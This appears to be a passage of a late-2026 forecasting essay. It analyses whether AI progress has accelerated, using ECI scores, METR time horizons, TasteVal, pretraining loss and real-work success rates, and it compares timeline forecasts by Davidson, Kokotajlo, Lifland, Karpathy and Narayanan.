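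The fourth measure used WeirdML V2, a benchmark of machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted the scores best. Epoch AI had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change in speed. Still, the three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and math, where a computer can check the answers and RL works well. Progress on work that is harder to check may have sped up less.

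METR's estimate of the pace of progress rose by more than Epoch AI's 40%. In its first report, METR estimated a doubling time of seven months and noted, from only six data points, that progress since 2024 might be faster. A later update included more models, and the horizons of those from 2024 and 2025 doubled about every 3.5 months, according to *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a post about the update. A 40% faster pace would have shortened the doubling time only to five months. Errors in the human timings probably don't explain the gap, because doubling times barely changed when ErnestScribbler varied those timings. The choice of models for the newer trend line probably matters more.

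The estimated ECI break came five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, so reasoning models, the obvious explanation, don't quite fit the dates. Epoch AI's scores also show non-reasoning models improving faster. The best non-reasoning score rose by 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11 points in the year to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's average for non-reasoning models, 6 points a year, hides this difference. The flat year could be partly due to an error in GPT-4's score, which has a 90% interval nine points wide. If not, something besides reasoning was already improving models in early 2024.

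### Research taste after December 2025

The strongest statistical evidence for a change in late 2025 comes from *TasteVal*, by Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn of P-Zero Research. They measured how well a model designs experiments on a given problem and learns from the results, which is one part of research taste. They wrote eight new AI research tasks on subjects such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models.

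The tested model proposes experiments in words and reads reports on the results. A second AI, the same one in every run, writes the code, so the tested model's coding skill hardly matters. Each run has a budget of 40 hours on one high-end Nvidia chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, gave them the same budget and AI coder, and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline.

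The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the best human needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model reached it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn ran 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, six times per task.

A single exponential explained 82% of the variation in the leading models' multipliers. Two exponentials explained 96%, with the break found by a Chow scan at 11 December 2025, the release date of GPT-5.2. In a bootstrap, the probability of such a strong result without a break was below 0.1%. The multiplier doubled every 14.0 months before the break (95% interval 6.6 to 54) and every 3.0 months afterwards (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). These intervals don't overlap, even though they allow for uncertainty about the break's date. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (interval 1.15 to 4.37).

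The quality of the final results, regardless of how much computing a model used, shows no such acceleration. Relative to the experts, it doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period. Both findings can be right because experts' scores rise slowly toward the end. If the best human spends the last 20 of the 40 hours raising the score by 5%, a model whose work is only 5% better at every stage would match the human's final score in 20 hours and get a multiplier of 2. As models approach the flat part of the human curve, steady gains in quality can therefore produce accelerating savings in computing. Those savings are valuable to a company short of chips, but they are weaker evidence that the models' judgment began to improve faster.

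A side test also suggests steady progress. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the results of experiments that the coder had already run. The models' errors have shrunk gradually since GPT-4 Turbo. If that trend continued, models would not close 90% of the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction until October 2030.

The tasks are also easier to check than most frontier research, and nobody tested whether the models could choose a problem worth solving. None of the models' 540 official submissions contained a component that was new to the literature. Withholding the scoring rule roughly halved the multipliers of both Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 5. Because the drop was similar for both models, the comparison gives no sign that progress is slower on less well-defined problems, but it used only four tasks.

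Jaffe and Sherburn then tried their result in the AI Futures Model, the full simulation that Kokotajlo and Lifland's group uses for its timelines. It needs a figure for how fast taste improves as general capability rises. Kokotajlo's setting was one doubling for about every 8 ECI points, and they replaced it with 4.6, the rate since the break. The effects were large:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's setting | *TasteVal*'s rate |
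|---|---|---|
| Chance that better taste alone makes each doubling of research speed faster than the last | 51% | 88% |
| Median date of artificial superintelligence, a milestone beyond TED-AI | mid-2030 | late 2028 |
| Chance of artificial superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

The evidence for changing the setting is weaker than the table may suggest. The 95% interval for the new rate runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling, which includes Kokotajlo's original value. The calculation also assumes that untested parts of taste improve as fast as the tested part, and that a rate measured on one chip applies to a laboratory with very many chips. Jaffe and Sherburn call the calculation a naive extrapolation and not a forecast.

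### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Language models first learn to predict text, which is called pretraining, and are then trained with RL. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued that other training methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. He published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code that the models had not trained on.

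Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected lines to these figures for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. On that fit, loss fell more between February and November than it had from 2022 to early 2026. The ratio depends on the method, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten times.

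The ratio is high partly because OpenAI's earlier progress was slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, also had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, a larger model released fourteen months earlier. A chart of only the best loss so far would therefore show little new progress until after GPT-5.5.

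The measurement is also in doubt. OpenAI's test sample is small, and Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape could be an artifact, which Mowshowitz thought possible but unlikely. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the published figures don't correct for this, they may understate progress in 2024 and make the early line too flat. That would exaggerate the ratio of seven, but a change made in 2024 could not by itself create a bend in 2026.

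Anthropic's figures give some support for a wider acceleration. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, includes the company's own loss curve. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, with less of a flat period than OpenAI's. The two companies tested on different text, so their curves can't be compared directly.

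### Why capability scores didn't bend with the loss

If base models began improving several times faster, capability scores should probably show it. METR's researchers expected a break in both the ECI and the METR Capability Index (MCI), the scale Kinniment and colleagues used in their November update, but found none in either at the matching date.

In a research note of 5 December, three of them proposed an explanation. A model's score depends both on how well its base model predicts text and on how well it uses a long output, for instance to reason in steps. Models can get better at using long outputs while their loss hardly changes, and on both indices they can write as much as they need.

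OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributed this gap largely to RL. Kaplan similarly found that large-scale RL had raised the capability scores of Anthropic's models a lot but barely changed their loss.

This is a good explanation for 2024 and 2025, when scores climbed while OpenAI's loss stayed flat, but it needs an extra assumption for early 2026. If better base models suddenly added more to the scores while the total kept rising at the same rate, the gains from longer outputs must have slowed at about the same time. That may have happened, but METR offered the idea as one possible explanation, in a note it had reviewed less thoroughly than its full reports.

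The ECI's growth may have sped up since then. From September 2024 to June 2026, the leading scores on Epoch AI's list stayed within about two points of a straight line that rises 14 points a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still gave that rate on 5 November. Extending the line gives about 168 for early November, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, with GPT-6.2 Astra close behind. The six-point gap equals about five months of progress at the old rate and is twice the usual margin of error on a single score. However, two models released within weeks of each other are too little evidence to tell whether the ECI has jumped once or started rising faster.

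### Competing explanations

Reinforcement learning (RL) could produce a temporary burst of faster progress. If a company raises RL's share of its training compute from 1% to 50%, its RL compute grows fiftyfold even if the total stays the same. At Epoch AI's figure of 5x a year for the growth of training compute, the same increase would take almost two and a half years. After that, the share can at most double, so RL compute can grow little faster than the total.

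nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong, used this idea to question whether the whole field sped up twice. In this account, the 2024 break in the ECI was really a break for OpenAI, whose models then led the field. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar in 2024 but roughly doubled their pace in late 2025 and caught up. Each company had one acceleration of about the same size, so Anthropic's could simply be the RL speed-up arriving later.

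Epoch AI's scores fit the Anthropic half of this quite well. Anthropic's best score rose about 13.5 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude Opus 4.5, and a year later Fable 5.2 scored 24 points higher than Opus 4.5. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) preferred to explain METR's chart of Anthropic models by combining a one-off jump with the larger Mythos models and a slope 1.63 times steeper. METR had argued only that a jump alone didn't fit.

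The idea that each company accelerated only once is now less certain for OpenAI. Its best score rose about 16 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, then 12 points in the seven months to GPT-6.2 Astra, or about 21 a year. That would be a second acceleration. But with a margin of three points on each score, the recent rate could be anywhere from 14 to 29 points a year, so OpenAI may not have sped up again.

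Another explanation is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. This can't easily explain *TasteVal*'s break in December 2025, because agents became much more useful only in November, and OpenAI must have done most of the work on GPT-5.2 by then. The explanation is more plausible for models developed during 2026. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration. He wrote that soon after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, so his judgment predates the models now above the ECI trend.

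OpenAI's loss may have a more ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. The company's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI would also have had far more computing power than it used for its last successful large run, which allowed several quick increases in scale. gw didn't claim to know that this was the cause, but called it the hypothesis that any other explanation has to beat.

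The backlog explanation fits the flat stretch before 2026, the bend around March, and the weaker acceleration at Anthropic, which had no such backlog. AI-assisted research explains the timing less specifically. If the backlog explanation is right, OpenAI's loss should soon fall more slowly as the backlog runs out. If AI is doing more of the research, the faster decline should continue and become clearer at other companies.

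### Signs of a plateau

Some forecasters expect AI progress to level off rather than accelerate, with today's growth being the steep part of an S-curve. The standard S-curve, the logistic, reaches its midpoint at half its ceiling. A claim that growth has already passed the midpoint on this curve is therefore easy to check, because it implies a ceiling of at most double the present level.

In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. If horizons had already passed the midpoint of their growth curve by then, they could never exceed 24 hours, but the leading models reached about 40 hours by November. Some doubt remains because the February estimate has a wide interval, and its upper end of 66 hours would allow a ceiling of 132 hours. The ECI also shows no sign of a plateau, with the best score rising from 156 in February to 174 in November.

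The S-curve could still have a later midpoint. If horizons are only now reaching it, they will level off at about 80 hours and never reach a work-year. Nothing in the data requires this, and so far each month without a slowdown has raised the lowest possible ceiling for an S-curve.

### The window under each reading

The 2024 acceleration is well established for programming and math, because it appears on several measures and has lasted for two years. A second acceleration across the whole field is not well established, because *TasteVal* found one in the use of computing but not in the quality of results, OpenAI's loss has a good alternative explanation, and only the newest models are clearly above the ECI trend.

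Time horizons, which most window forecasts extrapolate, have kept growing at roughly their post-2024 pace. They rose from 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to about 40 hours a year later, doubling about every four months. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between, but doubling every two months would have produced a horizon of more than 300 hours.

The table shows what each reading implies for the time from December 2026 until horizons reach one work-year and ten work-years.

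| Reading | Doubling time | One work-year | Ten work-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pace doubles again | 1.8 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| The post-2024 pace lasts | 3.6 months | 20 months | 32 months |
| A burst from RL and delayed pretraining ends in six months | 3.6 months, then 7 | 34 months | 57 months |
| The old pace returns at once | 7 months | 40 months | 63 months |

The post-2024 pace is the best starting point because it is based on the most recent data and assumes no further change in speed. Of the alternatives, an immediate return to the old pace is the least likely, because no measure has slowed yet. It is harder to dismiss the possibility that the current pace is a burst about to end, or that it is about to double. The dates for reaching the work-year in those two scenarios are two years apart.

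New models should show fairly soon whether progress has changed speed. In June 2027, the leading model's time horizon would be about 70 hours at the old pace, 130 at the post-2024 pace and 400 if the pace had doubled. A burst of faster progress that ends that June would look just like the post-2024 pace until then, so identifying it would take several more months of releases.

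## Do benchmark trends match real work?

The forecasts so far assume that an AI with a 40-hour time horizon can do 40-hour pieces of somebody's job. In figures OpenAI has published on its own employees' work, agents fail more than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. A gap like this might only delay the end of the window. It might also mean that agents are improving more slowly at real work than on benchmarks, which would matter much more to a long forecast.

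### METR's longer and vaguer tasks

By the spring of 2026, METR was running out of hard tasks. It reported in a March research note that no task in its suite took a person more than 30 hours, and that the choice of tasks could often double or halve a model's horizon. On November 20, Kinniment and colleagues published an update with new tasks that should take people far longer. The 40-hour horizon and 3.6-month doubling time in the forecasts so far come from that update.

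Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. On the older suite, about 80% of METR's estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, compared with a factor of three for a single timed attempt. Errors this large tend to inflate the best models' measured horizons, because the tasks with the longest estimates are disproportionately ones whose length was overestimated. The March note's rough correction lowered the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, with a possible range of zero to 60%. If the same correction applies to the new suite, the 40-hour horizon falls to 28 hours. At the current pace, that reduction equals less than two months of progress, and even a 60% cut equals less than five.

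METR also added open-ended tasks that no program can score. In one, models designed evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reinforcement learning is harder to use on work like this, partly because the feedback is slow. A researcher who picks a new direction may wait months to learn whether it was a good choice. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised by the weak results on open-ended work, according to Newsroom America.

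The models are improving at evaluation design, though. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar," while a year earlier the models were "clearly below the bar." That is a substantial change, but two verbal grades are too few to establish a trend. METR has only a few tasks of this kind, and its researcher Matt Putz expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish. Forecasters who care about SAR therefore have the least data on research taste, the ability that matters most for it.

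### When ten times longer isn't ten times harder

Even on tasks with checkable answers, the time a person needs is only a proxy for difficulty. In their October reanalysis of METR's data, Fithian and Drew Nguyen found that difficulty for an AI barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. A curve with this flat stretch predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's straight line did, on all twelve of their accuracy measures.

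Suppose each doubling of the time a task takes a human adds 0.2 units of difficulty on the flat stretch, up to 30 minutes, and 1 unit above it. Going from 3 minutes to 30 takes 3.3 doublings and adds 0.7 units, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes the same number of doublings and adds 3.3 units. Models that gain one unit every four months would go from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks in under three months, then need another 13 months to reach five-hour tasks. A forecaster who extrapolated from the flat stretch would expect five-hour tasks about ten months too early.

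METR's published chart shows little sign of this kink because each point comes from a straight-line fit to tasks of every length. Fithian and Nguyen's estimates of ability, once rescaled, nearly matched METR's horizons, and did so more closely than their own corrected horizons. The chart may therefore be best read as a measure of ability, with hours as labels. Fithian and Nguyen did not challenge the chart's exponential growth, so the pace is reasonably secure, but the number of hours assigned to each level of ability is less so.

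The labels above 40 hours matter most for the length of the window. If difficulty rises half as steeply between a working week and a working year as it does for shorter tasks, models that keep gaining ability at the same rate will go from week-long to year-long tasks in about 10 months instead of 20. If it rises twice as steeply, they will need about 41 months. METR's data can't yet rule out either case.

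Outside software, the hours a task takes a human may be a poor scale for measuring AI ability. Fithian and Nguyen cite a METR study of video understanding and a later study of a broad range of economically relevant tasks, both of which found that human time predicted AI success poorly. A forecaster can't use longer horizons on software tasks to work out how many doublings remain before TED-AI, which has to beat experts at virtually everything.

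### Agents at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it has reached its goal of building an automated "research intern," by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set the company's research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

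OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up under the same main title, examined where agents remain uneven. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of research tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
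| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates varied widely around the average. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models for users. AI researchers still find agents useful enough to spend up to $23,000 a day on them, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

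The October figures imply a 50% horizon of roughly 2.2 hours if we place each success rate at the middle of its band and draw METR's curve through the two points. The benchmark horizon of 40 hours is about 18 times longer.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It says some components of the work are becoming automated, but people remain involved.

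### Naam's comparison

Naam based his ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google on the companies' internal data, at the stricter level of 80% success. According to Faisal, Naam estimated the real horizons at about nine minutes for Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes for OpenAI. Naam inferred the matching models' benchmark horizons from their ECI scores, and his ratios imply benchmark horizons between six and nine hours.

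Naam also gives much larger ratios, 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google. Those compare the companies' records with the best model from any developer on September 1, which had an inferred horizon of 26.7 hours. The smaller ratios are a fairer test of benchmarks because they compare like with like.

He attributes the gap to selection. Benchmarks need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, and much real work can't be marked that way. METR (2025) had already found an example of this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the project maintainers' automatic tests on 38% of a set of real software issues, but when METR reviewed 15 of the model's code changes by hand, none was good enough to merge without further work.

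Naam's post responds to three objections: that the ECI may be the wrong index, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and that some real tasks may be impossible.

Naam's result doesn't depend much on the choice of index. METR's direct measurement gives a horizon of about 40 hours at 50% success, and GPT-5's 50% horizon was 5.5 times its 80% horizon. The same ratio today would give an 80% horizon of about seven hours, within the range Naam got from the ECI. METR also found in its March note that other reasonable curves can raise 80% horizons by up to 100%, which would make the gap larger.

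Anthropic's lead is harder to judge. A heavily redacted METR study found in November that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, and Naam complains that Anthropic had METR remove the most compelling evidence. The window's endpoints depend on whichever company reaches them first, so data from OpenAI and Google could make the window look too long. But for that to happen, Anthropic's models would have to be much better at real work than their benchmark scores suggest, and higher scores alone would not be enough. Hong included Claude Fable 5.2 in Epoch AI's test on real work, and all six models fell short of the organization's standard for employees.

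Impossible tasks are the most serious problem for the figures of 33 and 41. An employee might give an agent a task with missing files, a contradictory request or an idea that doesn't work. If 20% of tasks are like this, no AI can succeed 80% of the time at any length, so every AI's 80% horizon is zero. On a curve as steep as GPT-5's, the 80% horizon shrinks by a factor of 2.3 if 10% of tasks are impossible, 5.5 if 15% are, and about 40 if 19% are. A 19% share could therefore produce Naam's whole gap.

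The same 19% would shorten the 50% horizon by a factor of only 1.8. The gap at that level is about 18-fold, so a tenfold difference would remain. Impossible tasks also can't explain most of the failures in the two-to-four-hour band, where agents doubled their success rate in seven months.

Some of the remaining gap may come from different baselines for human completion time. METR's testers are new to each project, while OpenAI's estimates may be for a researcher who knows the code. If a newcomer would need three times as long, OpenAI's tasks are three times longer in METR's units, and the tenfold gap shrinks to about threefold. Naam is right that benchmark horizons overstate what agents can do alone in real jobs, but they could overstate it by a factor of anywhere from about three to more than thirty.

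### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index measures real work without relying on automatic scoring or a scale of human hours. Mazeika and colleagues built it from paid freelance projects, and it measures how often an agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. When they introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported a score of 41.3% for that model, compared with about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

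The odds of success, meaning the ratio of successes to failures, rose about 27-fold. METR's horizon grew about eightfold over roughly the same year, which on GPT-5's curve would raise the odds of success on a given task only about fivefold. The comparison is crude, because freelance projects may follow a different curve and the 2.5% starting score depends on very few projects. But even if the best agent's true success rate in 2025 had been 5%, the odds would have risen thirteenfold. Agents' performance on these projects shows no sign of falling further behind the benchmarks.

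An agent that fails at almost 60% of projects still can't replace a freelancer. Freelance projects also come with a brief, so the client has already decided what is worth making. In METR's evaluation-design task, the AI has to make that decision itself, and progress on that task could be slower.

### A fixed delay or a slower trend

If benchmark horizons exceed real ones by a constant factor, real work reaches every milestone later by a fixed amount:

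delay = doubling time × log2(gap)

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so the delay is 18 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months, or 35 months at the old pace of seven months.

A growing gap means that real horizons double more slowly than benchmark horizons do:

1 ÷ real doubling time = 1 ÷ benchmark doubling time − 1 ÷ gap's doubling time

If the benchmark horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the gap doubles every year, the real horizon doubles every 5.1 months. The table shows how long the 50% horizon on real work would then take to reach one work-year, starting from a benchmark horizon of 40 hours.

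| Gap today | Gap stays constant | Gap doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 months | 29 months |
| 3-fold | 26 months | 37 months |
| 10-fold | 32 months | 46 months |
| 33-fold | 38 months | 55 months |

Naam thinks the gap is growing. He found that OpenAI's real horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend or the AI 2027 scenario implied. Faisal says the gap with AI 2027 has roughly tripled since June and is now more than a hundredfold. That scenario assumed an accelerating trend, so the widening is partly evidence against the scenario. The gap with a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months could triple in four months only if the real horizon shrank by more than a quarter, and Naam found that it grew.

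OpenAI's four success rates provide another check, but the result depends on whether the fitted curve can have a different steepness in March and October or must have the same steepness in both.

| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, steepness can change | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon, steepness can change | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
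| 50% horizon, same steepness | 37 minutes | 2.5 hours | 3.5 months |
| 80% horizon, same steepness | 7 minutes | 28 minutes | 3.5 months |

With a changing steepness, the 80% horizon barely grows, as Naam found. But an 80% horizon of a few minutes is far below the shortest band, so small errors can change the estimate a lot. If agents had completed 33% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October instead of 35%, the estimate for that month would be 24 minutes, not 16. With a shared steepness, the slowdown disappears and the doubling time is almost exactly METR's. The March note found that a shared steepness predicted held-out results on METR's tasks better than separate ones did, which is some reason to prefer it here.

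OpenAI reports that its researchers give agents increasingly complex work, so October's three-hour tasks may also have been harder than March's. If so, agents improved faster than the success rates show.

At least for well-specified work, this evidence fits a roughly constant gap between benchmarks and real work better than a rapidly growing one. The case for a growing gap is stronger for work with slow feedback, such as setting research direction, but there is too little data on such work to estimate a growth rate. At the current pace, a tenfold gap would add a year to a forecast, and one that also doubled every year would add more than two years.

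Some forecasters have allowed for the gap in their choice of endpoint. Few of an engineer's tasks take a whole year, so someone who requires a one-year benchmark horizon for AC may have chosen such a long horizon because benchmark tasks are cleaner than real ones. Adding 18 months to that forecast would count the same difficulty twice. The delay belongs in forecasts whose endpoint is a length of real work, such as an agent that can take over a month-long project from an employee.

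## What have AI forecasters said, and how have they fared?

Some forecasters have directly estimated the length of a period like this window, rather than extrapolating benchmark results to an endpoint. The most detailed attempt dates from 2023, when agents could do very little useful work.

### Davidson's three years

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) summarizes Davidson's research for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily do all of them as well as a human professional. He weighted the tasks by economic value and counted what AI could do, whether or not anyone had adopted it. AI at his starting point is useful but limited, and his endpoint is a little below TED-AI, so the period is close to the window.

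Its length depends on how much more effective compute the second AI needs, and on how fast effective compute grows. (Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.) In the simplest case,

years = log(gap) ÷ log(growth factor per year)

Davidson's best guess for the gap was a factor of 10,000 in effective compute. He thought effective compute would probably grow more than 5x a year during the period and might grow 100x a year. Crossing the gap would take 5.7 years at 5x a year, three years at about 22x, and two years at 100x.

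The gap is very hard to estimate. Chimpanzees could probably not do 20% of our cognitive tasks even with the best training, yet human brains are only about three times as large as theirs. If tripling a model's size had a similar effect, crossing the gap would take only about 10 times as much training compute. But AI is much better suited to some tasks than others, such as those with plentiful data or answers that are easy to check, so it might do 20% of tasks long before it could do the rest. Davidson noted that most people in 1700 worked in agriculture, and that society may since have automated over 80% of that era's cognitive tasks with methods that don't come close to automating all of them. Evidence since 2023 favors a large gap, because models now solve famous math problems but can barely design a useful evaluation.

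AI also speeds up its own development in Davidson's model. He estimated that AI research goes about 1.3 times as fast once AI has automated 20% of its cognitive tasks, and about 1.8 times as fast at 40%. In his simulations, this feedback shortened the whole period by a factor of about 2.5. Assuming that full automation happens by 2100, he gave a 25% chance that the period lasts less than a year, a 50% chance that it lasts less than three years and an 80% chance that it lasts less than ten. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, which sets out the mathematics, gives a median length of 3.6 years, and a median date of 2045 for AI that could do every cognitive task.

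Davidson based those odds on the assumption that full automation was very far away. When he lowered the training required for it by a factor of 100,000, the chance of a period under three years rose from 50% to 70%. AI has since improved much faster than a 2045 date would suggest, so his framework now implies a shorter period than his headline figure.

An update of the model in early 2025 reached the same conclusion. It raised the growth of effective compute from 2.5x a year to about 12x, following Epoch AI's data, and assumed that the best models of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. The forecast date for full automation moved from about 2040 to about 2030. In the central scenario, AI could do 20% of AI research tasks by the end of 2026, half by the end of 2027 and all of them by the end of 2028, which makes the period two years long. It is now the end of 2026, and the forecast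 looks about right or a little slow. OpenAI's agents complete more than a third of the company's two-to-eight-hour research tasks without help, although those tasks may not be typical of all its research.

In an interview recorded in October 2025, Ajeya Cotra estimated a different interval, the time between AI automating AI research and the arrival of uncontrollably powerful superintelligence. She thought it might be a year or less. This interval begins roughly where SAR ends the window for research, so it isn't a shorter estimate of Davidson's period. It matters more for Carlsmith's sweet spot, because it may be the only time anyone has to use automated researchers on safety.

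### From AC to TED-AI

Kokotajlo and Lifland's group also simulates AI speeding up AI research, but its AI Futures Model divides the process into stages.

Before AC, effective compute grows and AI takes over more of the coding, which lets researchers test ideas sooner. Each forecaster uses time horizons, coding uplift and company revenue to set the level of effective compute at which AC arrives.

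Between AC and SAR, the main obstacle is research taste. The model assumes that an AI's taste improves steadily with each doubling of effective compute, and better taste gets more progress out of the same experiments.

After SAR, AI researchers build better AI researchers, but ideas also get harder to find. If the AIs' research taste improves quickly enough, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last. If not, progress after SAR may still be fast, but the doublings don't keep getting shorter. The forecaster also has to choose how far TED-AI lies beyond SAR, measured by the difference between a median human researcher and a top one. In August, the group added the assumption that a company must train a new model before it benefits from new algorithms, which makes very fast progress less likely.

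The group's members adjust the model's output to reach their final forecasts. In an early version, Lifland's settings gave a median of five years from AC to superintelligence, but he expected two and Kokotajlo expected one and a half. For the date of AC, Lifland has instead forecast later than the model. The model behind AI 2027 gave December 2028 for a milestone slightly harder than AC, and he said 2030 to allow for mistakes in the model that he hadn't found.

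In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues published separate forecasts for AC, assuming that companies go as fast as the technology allows:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The forecasters' early dates are within five months of each other, but their late dates are 40 years apart. Much of the gap in late dates comes from how far each trusts the model. Halstead's settings gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by 2035. He found this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

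Less than three months later, the group moved its dates much earlier. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone was speeding up progress by 1.7x, and all of them now expect SAR in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, had given SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

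They checked the new date with several simple extrapolations. Extending the recent growth in research taste gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty in the inputs. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gave late 2027, and the slowest method gave mid-2028. They also reran the full model and kept only the simulations in which AI was already speeding up progress by 1.7x in November. The median date for SAR in those runs was February 2027, but it moved later when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2x in May. Most of these methods depend heavily on recent data from Anthropic, so they aren't independent confirmations.

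### Forecasts of a decade or more

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that this would be the decade of agents, not the year. Fortune (2025) reported that he put artificial general intelligence (AGI) at least ten years away and thought companies were exaggerating what agents could do. *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (Willison, 2025) notes that by "agent" he meant something like an employee or intern you would hire, so his endpoint is close to the window's limit on jobs.

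Karpathy's reasons included that agents can't keep learning from what people tell them and are poor at using computers. He also drew on his years working on self-driving cars at Tesla, where an impressive demonstration came long before a dependable product. In his experience, each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99% or from 99% to 99.9%, takes about the same amount of work.

METR's curve gives a rough estimate of how long it takes to add a nine of reliability. On a curve as steep as GPT-5's, raising an agent's success rate on tasks of a given length from 90% to 99% takes a little over four doublings of the time horizon, or about 15 months at 3.6 months per doubling. At that pace, an agent that completes half of all 40-hour tasks today would complete 99% of them in two and a half years. At the old pace of seven months per doubling, it would need almost five years. So reliability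 could delay the end of the window by years, but by a full decade only if progress slows or real jobs require several more nines. Karpathy also gave his forecast five weeks before the release of Claude Opus 4.5, when agents were much less useful than they are now.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their work at Princeton, expect AI to change the economy over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argued that AI is a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet, and that such technologies transform society only as fast as people and organizations can adapt. They have kept this view as AI has improved. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), published the same day as the November revision to SAR in 2027, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still expected human and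 organizational change to limit the pace more than AI's capabilities do.

However, Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, called the framework correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity," such as AI that improves itself. He thought people should take that possibility seriously but denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

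In a note from September, Narayanan explained why. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, which people had expected to make engineers obsolete. The teams still need engineers, they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. He expects the same in other fields, with AI taking over any work that someone can specify as a task and people doing the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify.

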